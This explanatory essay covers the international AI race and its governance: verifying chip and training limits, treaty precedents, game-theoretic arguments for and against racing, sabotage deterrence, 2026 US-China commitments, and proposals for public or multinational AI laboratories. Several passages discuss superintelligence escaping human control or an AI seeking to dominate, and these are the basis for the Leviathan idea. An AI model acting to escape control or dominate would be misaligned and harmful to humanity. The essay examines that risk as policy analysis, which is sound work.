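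Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to control on both counts, especially if governments kept its data centres separate from those that run military AI. That separation may be hard to achieve, because the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell general-purpose models, and each new model can be both a product and a step towards the next one. Inspectors would have to decide when ordinary product development became a superintelligence project.

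### Smaller training runs and copied models

More efficient training makes cheating easier to hide. Suppose a state conceals 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, as in the earlier example, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 97 days a year later, and in 32 days the year after that. Inspectors who visited every six months would catch the first run but could miss the other two. An agreement that covered only the largest runs would already miss some very capable models, as California's threshold does.

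Developers may also learn to spread a training run across many small sites, which Katzke and Futerman acknowledge would make control harder. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. If so, chip inspections can only delay its development.

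Open-weight models also make compliance harder to check. The best of them are only a few months behind the best closed models. A state could download one and train it further with much less computing power than it would need to start from scratch. Inspectors who saw only this later training would underestimate what the finished model could do. States could agree to stop the release of weights for more capable models, but they would have to agree before those models were released, and some companies and countries depend on open models to compete.

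### Lessons from older weapons treaties

Nuclear treaties offer the best precedent for timely inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could quickly turn either into a weapon. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. An AI agreement could likewise require the most frequent inspections where a state that cheated could advance fastest.

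Nuclear inspectors have also failed. Before the 1991 Gulf War they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared, and missed a secret weapons programme. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Other countries knew a great deal about its programme but could not agree on how to stop it.

Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and stationed inspectors outside each other's factories, even though they were enemies. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Inspectors can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state can also copy a stolen model in minutes, which it cannot do with plutonium.

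Biological weapons are a more worrying comparison because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but includes no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded an enormous secret weapons programme. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspections might expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security, which would arise with AI too.

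The record on chemical weapons is more encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants, so governments can monitor a large civilian industry without closing it down. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria nevertheless used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Most of the states that gave up these weapons also no longer thought they needed them, and governments do not think that about the most capable AI.

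### The case for racing

Because verification is so uncertain, some people conclude that a country should try to win the AI race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose the general view, identify four assumptions behind it. The first is that developers can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task. The second is that AGI would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else. The third is that a country's security and prosperity depend on who controls AGI. The fourth is that some rival is already racing to build it or is likely to.

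Someone who accepts all four will see restraint as letting an authoritarian government dominate the world. A rival's promise to stop would not help much if nobody could check it, because one successful violation could have permanent effects.

Aschenbrenner also makes a safety argument for racing. He argues that a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to make AI safer. A country with a twelve-month lead, unlike one with a one-month lead, can pause for six months and still be first. He hopes the United States could then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. Other supporters of rapid progress argue that researchers need capable models to learn how to control them, and that such models could do some of the research. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety research.

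The safety argument depends on the leader being willing to slow down. In September 2026 President Trump put the American lead at a year or more but said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives a different reason for staying ahead, describing the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That reason does not justify giving up any of the lead by slowing down.

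A lead may also be less valuable than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state may need to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them. A rival can catch up, at least for a while, by stealing the leading model. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security against theft, and only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

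### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence but conclude that states should not race. If superintelligence would let a state overpower a nuclear-armed rival, that rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The state can avoid this danger only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, if it keeps the project secret, or if its rivals think they can win too. An AI that could defeat a superpower would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. They also argue that even a controlled superintelligence could concentrate power inside the winning country.

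They therefore think that the states face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

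Another of their examples shows why states might race anyway. American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider just as bad. They build it because 10% is less than 20%. Inspections that reduced the perceived chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision.

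Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing the racers' payoffs one step at a time. These payoffs represent only which outcomes a state prefers.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | State races alone | Both race | State holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing carries more catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
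| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Their conclusion depends heavily on the last step. In the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, both choices bring 3, and if the rival races, racing brings 1 and holding back brings 0. Only the assumed benefits of cooperation make holding back the better response to a rival that also holds back. With the final numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will. Somebody who doubts that cooperation can work will not accept the payoff of 5 for mutual restraint, and will still see a reason to race.

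The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of the risks, and leaders' beliefs about that size matter more than the size itself. A government that thinks loss of control is very unlikely will think it is in a prisoner's dilemma even if it is in a trust dilemma. Trump has consistently dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

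The October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues sorts the dangers of a race into three kinds: a country losing the race, a country provoking a war, and humanity losing control of AI. Two of its three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so it is not independent support for its case, but it deals more directly with Aschenbrenner's plan. Rendall and colleagues object to his assumption that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and could then pressure China into a safety regime or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

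Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and no clear public signs that the Chinese government is trying to get there first. The United States has been inconsistent too, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

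This weakens the claim that a race is inevitable, but it cannot rule out a secret programme. Chinese companies could also compete hard for commercial reasons, even if their government has no plan for superintelligence. The problem extends beyond two countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several whose developers dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects are likely to reach the frontier, though cheaper training would improve their chances.

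Rendall and colleagues expect sharing safety research to be easier than limiting AI. No country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about controlling AI. Such sharing also needs no inspections. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But some methods that make AI easier to control also make it more useful, and governments will be more reluctant to share those.

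### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Rivals might also restrain each other by threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every major power expected this, none would try to build superintelligence.

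A state can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project without a treaty and without trusting the rival. The sabotage doesn't have to be certain to succeed. If it cuts a racing state's payoff from 5 to 0 in the two-developer game, then racing against a careful rival is worse than being careful when sabotage succeeds more than 40% of the time. But the rival has to notice the project in time, so deterrence needs intelligence gathering much as a treaty needs inspectors.

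Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the arrangement would stay stable. Developers could use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and even in wartime, cyberattacks have seldom done severe damage to a chosen target. If sabotage stopped working, states would have only missiles left. A state might then bomb a data centre, possibly one belonging to a nuclear power, because it wrongly believed that a dangerous training run was under way there.

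Deterrence also requires leaders on each side to know what would provoke an attack. Nuclear powers can recognise a nuclear explosion, but no one has agreed which AI capabilities are unacceptable, and the most advanced systems keep improving. Bombs also cannot undo an improvement in algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to delay superintelligence at most, though the delay could give states time to negotiate. They leave open whether deterrence would be more or less likely than a race to lead to nuclear war.

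Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very fast. So the threat of attack may be least believable early on, when sabotage would be easiest, and most believable when little time is left to correct a mistake.

### Do states already have a duty to regulate?

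The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that, even without a new treaty, states are obliged to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even if nobody can say how large that risk is. They derive this duty from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against possibly irreversible harm.

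Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. The right to life is also harder to invoke against China, where it matters most, because China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main human rights treaty that protects this right. A government could even use the right to life to defend racing, by arguing that it must protect its people from an enemy's AI.

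The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the treaty does not specifically address extinction and leaves out national defence. An international court could still strengthen the legal argument for restraining AI. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have legal duties to prevent serious harm to the climate. Such opinions are not binding, but campaigners and smaller countries can cite them.

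### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the talks as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this agreement in their published accounts of their meeting, as Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reported.

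The formal AI talks then lapsed for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Officials held the first session shortly before Xi visited Washington in September.

After that visit, both governments published commitments to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House put these in a fact sheet, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports a matching statement from China's Foreign Ministry. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports that earlier talks had considered notifying the other side of incidents serious enough to affect national security.

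In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. The United States was offering to cooperate on safety while trying to slow China's AI development.

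Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent went further, saying in a television interview that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference. Trump also told another journalist that both countries wanted moderate safety regulations.

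| Date in 2026 | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September | Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Published by both governments |
| September | Channel for AI incidents | Published by both governments |
| November 10 | Exchange of testing methods | Expectation in Bessent's prepared speech |
| November 19 | Working together to keep AI under human control | Xi's position, as reported by Chinese state media |
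| November 20 | Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's account in an interview |
| November 20 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's spoken remark |

The military agreement that Bessent described does not appear in any written statement released after the Shenzhen talks. It would cover much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but nobody has said what counts as a major operation or as human involvement. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation within seconds might count as involved. Inspectors could not tell by looking at a weapon whether a person controlled it, and a software update could add or remove human control overnight. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, has meanwhile announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones.

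The written commitments don't limit what either country may build, so they are easier to keep and inspectors have nothing to verify. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi could discuss this in December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

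A working channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, a prompt warning might persuade China that it was not under attack. But China would have to believe the warning, and each side would have to be willing to admit its own embarrassing failures to its main rival within hours.

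## Should governments develop general-purpose AI themselves?

Safety rules, lawsuits and treaties mostly leave companies to build AI and try to change their incentive to hurry. Hendrycks and colleagues went further in their June 2023 paper, suggesting that governments may eventually need direct control of general-purpose AI because private developers may never take full account of the risks they impose on other people. Countries could, for example, run a single joint project to develop advanced AI and make it safe, as European countries do for particle physics at CERN.

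The suggestion takes up one paragraph and leaves open who would run the project, who would pay for it and what would happen to existing companies. Other writers have answered those questions very differently.

### What changes when one body decides

In the two-developer game, each developer gets 3 if both are careful, for a total of 6. The total falls to 5 if one races and to 2 if both do. An authority that ran both developers and wanted the highest total would make both careful. It would need no penalties or inspections, because it would have no rival that might cheat.

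This depends on the payoffs. If a developer that raced alone got 7 instead of 5, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the authority would do best by letting one team race while the other held back. It would have both teams take care only if it also counted harm to bystanders. A government has more reason than a company to count that harm, because some of the bystanders are its citizens.

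But only some of the people harmed by a race are a government's own citizens. Suppose, as in the earlier liability example, that racing does an expected harm of 10 to other people, spread evenly across the world's population. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a government that cared only about Americans would count a harm of 0.4, which is less than the 1 or 2 it gains by racing. A group of countries would need more than a fifth of the world's population before the harm to its own people outweighed the gain of 2 from racing against a careful rival.

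Two rival national projects would therefore bring the race back. If the American and Chinese governments each ran a laboratory, they would face the same payoffs as the two companies. Rendall and colleagues expect such a race to encourage secrecy, take time and money away from safety research, and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

### Four kinds of public control

People talk loosely of "a CERN for AI" or "a Manhattan Project for AI", but these would affect a race in quite different ways.

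| Design | Who decides | Who has access | Private work | Pressure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint international laboratory | Member states | Researchers from member states, and others if it publishes its results | Continues | Rivalry between members' public projects |
| Exclusive laboratory with a ban elsewhere | Member states | Vetted staff, while all members share the benefits | Stops above a limit on computing power | Rivalry between companies, and between the states that join |
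| National crash programme | One government | That government and its contractors | Continues unless the government absorbs it | Rivalry between the companies it absorbs |
| Public ownership or direction of companies | The government, as far as its shares or legal powers allow | Customers, unless the government restricts sales | Continues under public influence | Rivalry between companies, if the government controls all of them |

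### A joint laboratory like CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, and about twice as many belong to it now. Each member has one vote on CERN's council and pays in proportion to its national income. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available.

CERN is a good model for sharing an expensive machine, but it has never had a monopoly on particle physics. Fermilab, an American laboratory, ran a rival accelerator until 2011 and competed with CERN to find the Higgs boson. An AI laboratory modeled on CERN would be one more competitor unless governments also restrained AI companies. Governments could also share the results of particle physics freely because those results have little immediate commercial or military value, whereas publishing a leading AI model would help everyone in the race.

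A scientific mission does not shield a joint laboratory from politics. CERN ended most of its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Its experiments continued, but a joint AI laboratory that lost the United States or China in a similar dispute would lose its main purpose.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies to bring the largest training runs together at secure sites. It would start with a pilot project, increase funding according to the results, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one country or by large technology companies. But China would become involved only at the last stage, and until then it might see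 little difference between this partnership and an American crash programme.

### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban on the rest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *Taking control* (2023) sets out the same plan and argues that it would put the most dangerous systems under democratic oversight.

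Member states would ban everyone else from training runs above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 operations. Cloud-computing companies would refuse larger jobs. These companies already track the size of training runs, so members could enforce the ban domestically without a new monitoring system. Members would also keep a chip registry and withhold advanced chips from countries that did not join or broke the rules.

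MAGIC would first try to match the abilities of existing models, at about the level of GPT-4, with systems that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable systems, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. A company could hardly stop and wait while its rivals kept selling. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs carry a "safety tax", since connecting a system to the internet or giving it more computing power makes it more attractive to buyers. They think unsafe systems would win in open competition, so they want the ban as well as the laboratory.

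The proposed limit was strict even for 2023. Belfield gives GPT-4's training as about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit. But if better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, as in the earlier examples, a model as capable as GPT-4 could be trained within the limit in less than three years. MAGIC would therefore keep lowering the limit. After enough reductions, the ban would reach ordinary university computers, and the proposal's promise to leave specialised systems such as medical imaging alone would become much harder to keep.

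Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments would agree to any of this. They imagine the United States and a few other countries passing national bans that grow into a treaty. As a precedent they cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry had a workable substitute for those chemicals, while MAGIC would have to invent one, and its supporters concede that they have little evidence so far that safer designs will work.

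### National crash programmes

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence before anyone else. Such a programme is meant to win the race between states, rather than end it as a joint laboratory is supposed to do.

A crash programme could still reduce the rivalry between American companies if it absorbed them all. It could also impose military-grade security, which none of them has. But Katzke and Futerman argue that it would have to work fast and in secret, without public input. In its hurry, they argue, it might finish its AI before it had a way to control it.

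The United States began the original Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb. By late 1944 American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, yet almost all the scientists stayed, and the work went on at full speed. If China is not racing to superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, an American programme might be equally hard to stop.

### Owning or directing the companies

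A government could also take over existing AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. In Italy, the Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI to protect public institutions from the power of large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the party has confused public ownership with technological independence, which private European companies could also provide.

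There is a precedent in nuclear technology, which the United States made a government monopoly in 1946. It did not let private companies own reactors until 1954. But the government had built the nuclear industry itself, while it would have to buy the AI industry, because the Constitution requires it to pay owners fairly for property it takes. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic was reportedly seeking a valuation near $2 trillion before its share sale. At those prices, the two companies alone would cost about $2.9 trillion, roughly two-fifths of annual federal spending.

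The Trump administration has instead been taking small stakes in companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, many of the deals are in chips, raw materials and quantum computing, and the government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel was worth roughly $41 billion after a recent fall in its share price.

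In July 2026 OpenAI reportedly offered the US government 5% of its shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the other leading companies to do the same, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Trump has presented such stakes as a way to share AI's profits with the public. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) asks how the money would reach the public and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell.

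A 5% stake would do little to slow a race and might speed it up. Suppose the government owned 5% of both developers in the two-developer game. It would receive 0.30 if both were careful, 0.25 if one raced and 0.10 if both raced. It would therefore want both to be careful, but the other shareholders could outvote it. If it owned 5% of only one developer, it would receive 0.15 when both were careful and 0.25 when its own developer raced alone, so it would profit from that developer's racing. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute makes a similar complaint about the existing stakes, comparing the government to a referee who owns part of the teams.

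Governments can gain control over companies for less than it would cost to buy them outright. In 2025 the Trump administration took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the government veto certain company decisions. A golden share in every leading AI developer could let a government block a dangerous release, though an ordinary licensing law could do the same.

A government can also pressure a company in which it owns no stake. In November 2026 the White House helped get Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive of Nvidia. Trump had called Huang essential to keeping the American lead over China, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026), so in this case the government's influence furthered the AI race.

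Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, thinks the companies welcome the state because they want protection from lawsuits and financial trouble. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, opposes the whole idea of state control. It points out that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that AI is as harmless as the earlier technologies turned out to be.

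### Does ending competition make a project safe?

Some of the best evidence against Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal is in the next chapter of their paper, which describes disasters in state-run projects that faced little competition.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Staff had maintained the laboratory's safety systems poorly and failed to follow procedure. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. At Chernobyl in April 1986, a badly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. The operators did not know that the reactor's emergency shutdown could briefly increase its power, a flaw that Soviet officials had already discovered and kept secret. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had warned NASA's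 managers the night before that cold weather might make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail.

It is debatable whether these projects faced little competition. The Sverdlovsk laboratory belonged to a secret weapons programme, so it was part of an arms race. NASA was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for satellite customers, and had promised many more shuttle flights than it could manage. Chernobyl is the clearest example of a project with little competition, although its staff also had a schedule to keep. The three cases show that public ownership does not make a dangerous project safe, but they are weaker evidence of how a project with no rivals would operate.

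Some accidents happen without any outside pressure, so they could also happen in a government laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers who were tidying their code accidentally reversed the reward for a model they were training to be helpful. Overnight, the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

A single laboratory would at least give such mistakes fewer places to happen. If five projects each had a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one accident would be 9.6%. A single project would have to be almost five times as accident-prone to be equally dangerous. It could also spend years testing each generation of AI before starting on the next, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, but only if the people in charge chose to, and politicians also set deadlines.

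A public AI laboratory would need a separate regulator with the power to stop its work. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the agency, partly because people had stopped trusting it to do both. France has produced most of its electricity for decades in reactors run by a state-controlled company, without an accident like Chernobyl, and a separate authority now regulates them. The threat of lawsuits would do less to keep a public laboratory careful, because people often cannot sue a government without its consent.

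### Money, secrecy, staff and outsiders

Belfield projected that by 2030 a leading training run could take 2 × 10^29 operations, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Supporters of joint projects cite this cost as a reason for them, since few companies or countries could pay so much alone. But the leading companies have found the money. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, most of which it could not cancel. A government that took over such a company would also take on its spending commitments.

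Training runs have also stayed smaller than that projection implies. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a two-thousandth of Belfield's figure for 2030. Smaller runs make a public laboratory more affordable but a ban on private ones much harder to enforce. Belfield says that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for all the institutions he proposes.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a joint laboratory is supposed to reassure everyone while protecting its models from theft. MAGIC would cut its computers off from the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and vet its research before sharing it even with member states. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project kept its purpose secret while employing about 130,000 people. The public didn't find out, but Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the bomb.

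Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. At CERN, two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, looked for the Higgs boson separately and could check each other's results. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a central laboratory might slow safety research by trying fewer approaches. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though more sites would be harder to secure.

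MAGIC's proponents expect scientists to join for the computing power and the chance to do work that would be illegal anywhere else. But recruits would have to accept monitoring of their private lives, possible imprisonment for leaks and a ban on similar work after they left. Those who disagreed with MAGIC's leaders could not leave to start their own AI company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. If a joint laboratory were set up without a ban on similar work elsewhere, its best people could leave for companies that pay in shares.

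Countries may also prefer to stay outside. In the two-developer game, membership would have to be worth more than the payoff of 2 a country gets by racing while everyone else is careful. MAGIC would offer its members a share of medical discoveries and, later, of the income from general-purpose AI, but outsiders can also use a medical discovery once doctors know about it. Withholding chips is a stronger incentive, and Belfield also relies on it, but it works least well on China, which is building its own chip industry.

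Trying to include every country also conflicts with security, because each new member adds people who might leak or steal a model. Hausenloy and colleagues would let any country join the ban and share the benefits, but would admit only selected scientists to the most advanced research. A government that did not trust the laboratory's staff would then have to rely on their account of the work done there.

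### Public projects in late 2026

Most current public projects supply computing power or scientific tools. In July 2026 the European Union invited bids for seven large computing centres, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). In October it launched RAISE, through which companies and foundations pledge models, data and computing time to researchers. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia and Google DeepMind among the first donors.

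CERN is building an AI model with the French company Mistral. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* says the model will learn from simulated particle collisions instead of text, so it will not be general-purpose AI. Other public institutions have built general-purpose models. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which anyone can download. It was well behind the leading companies' models.

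The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the nearest thing to a CERN for AI. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it in Paris on December 2, 2026, and Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) says that the European Commission is taking part. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the EFAI laboratory will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027.

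Under the plan described in Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the states will form a consortium to pool their computing power, and the consortium will own a nonprofit laboratory. The laboratory will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. Its first plans include tools for scientific research and models that predict how physical scenes change. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help.

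That comes to €160 million a year. Anthropic's reported commitments work out at about 300 times as much. The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year, or about 11,400 processors running all the time. At the speed assumed in the earlier inspection example, these could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in a year. That would be enough to train one large model, with little left over for anyone else's research.

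None of these projects has any power over what private companies develop. EFAI might reduce duplication among its seven members, but they want it to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese AI. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes French President Emmanuel Macron as saying at the close of the same Paris conference that "we want to win this race".

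EFAI's founders have promised open science but have not yet set the terms on which the laboratory will release its models. If it develops a leading model and publishes the weights, companies everywhere will be able to build on it, including the American and Chinese ones that Europe is trying to catch up with.

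## What is an "AI Leviathan", and how could it hold dangerous AIs in check?

The AI Leviathan that Hendrycks proposed in March 2023 is a coalition of AIs that would join with people against any AI that tried to dominate. It would do part of the work of restraining AI, which laws, treaties and public laboratories all rely on people to do. People may find that work difficult if some AI systems grow far more capable than they are.

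The name comes from *Leviathan* (1651), in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people should hand their power to one ruler or ruling assembly. By contrast, Hendrycks's coalition has no ruler, although people often summarise his proposal as a central authority over AI. The distinction matters because a coalition can fail in ways that a ruler cannot.

### Hobbes's sovereign

Hobbes imagined people living without any government, which he called the state of nature. He thought they would be roughly equal, because even the weakest could kill the strongest by trickery or joining forces with others. Everyone would therefore have reason to fear everyone else and to strike first. Promises to keep the peace would be worth little, because anyone who kept one would be at the mercy of those who didn't.

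His solution was for all of them to agree with one another to give up their power to a sovereign, which would use it to keep the peace and defend them from outsiders. In Part II of the book, a majority chooses the sovereign, and the choice also binds those who voted against it. The subjects cannot change the form of government afterwards.

In his textbook, Hendrycks uses a game from the psychologist Steven Pinker to show how a sovereign changes people's incentives. Two neighbours each choose to be peaceful or aggressive. The table gives one neighbour's payoffs.

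| | Neighbour is peaceful | Neighbour is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, no sovereign | 5 | −100 |
| Aggressive, no sovereign | 10 | −50 |
| Peaceful, with a sovereign | 5 | −100 |
| Aggressive, with a sovereign | −5 | −250 |

Without a sovereign, aggression pays better whatever the neighbour does. The sovereign punishes an attack on a peaceful neighbour with a penalty of 15 and fighting an aggressive one with a penalty of 200, which makes peace the better choice in both cases. (The textbook's own table for the game without a sovereign adds 100 to the value of peace for profits from trade. With that addition, two peaceful neighbours would have no reason to attack each other in the first place.)

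The penalties could be smaller. A penalty above 5 would protect a peaceful neighbour from attack, and one above 50 would make peace the better response to an aggressor. The second figure is high because the sovereign in the table only punishes attackers, so a peaceful victim still loses 100, whereas Hobbes's sovereign would also defend the victim.

### Singletons and Moloch

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) described a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making body at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise went almost unnoticed. Even a moral code could be a singleton, if its followers favoured one another so reliably that everyone else found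 it worthwhile to join them.

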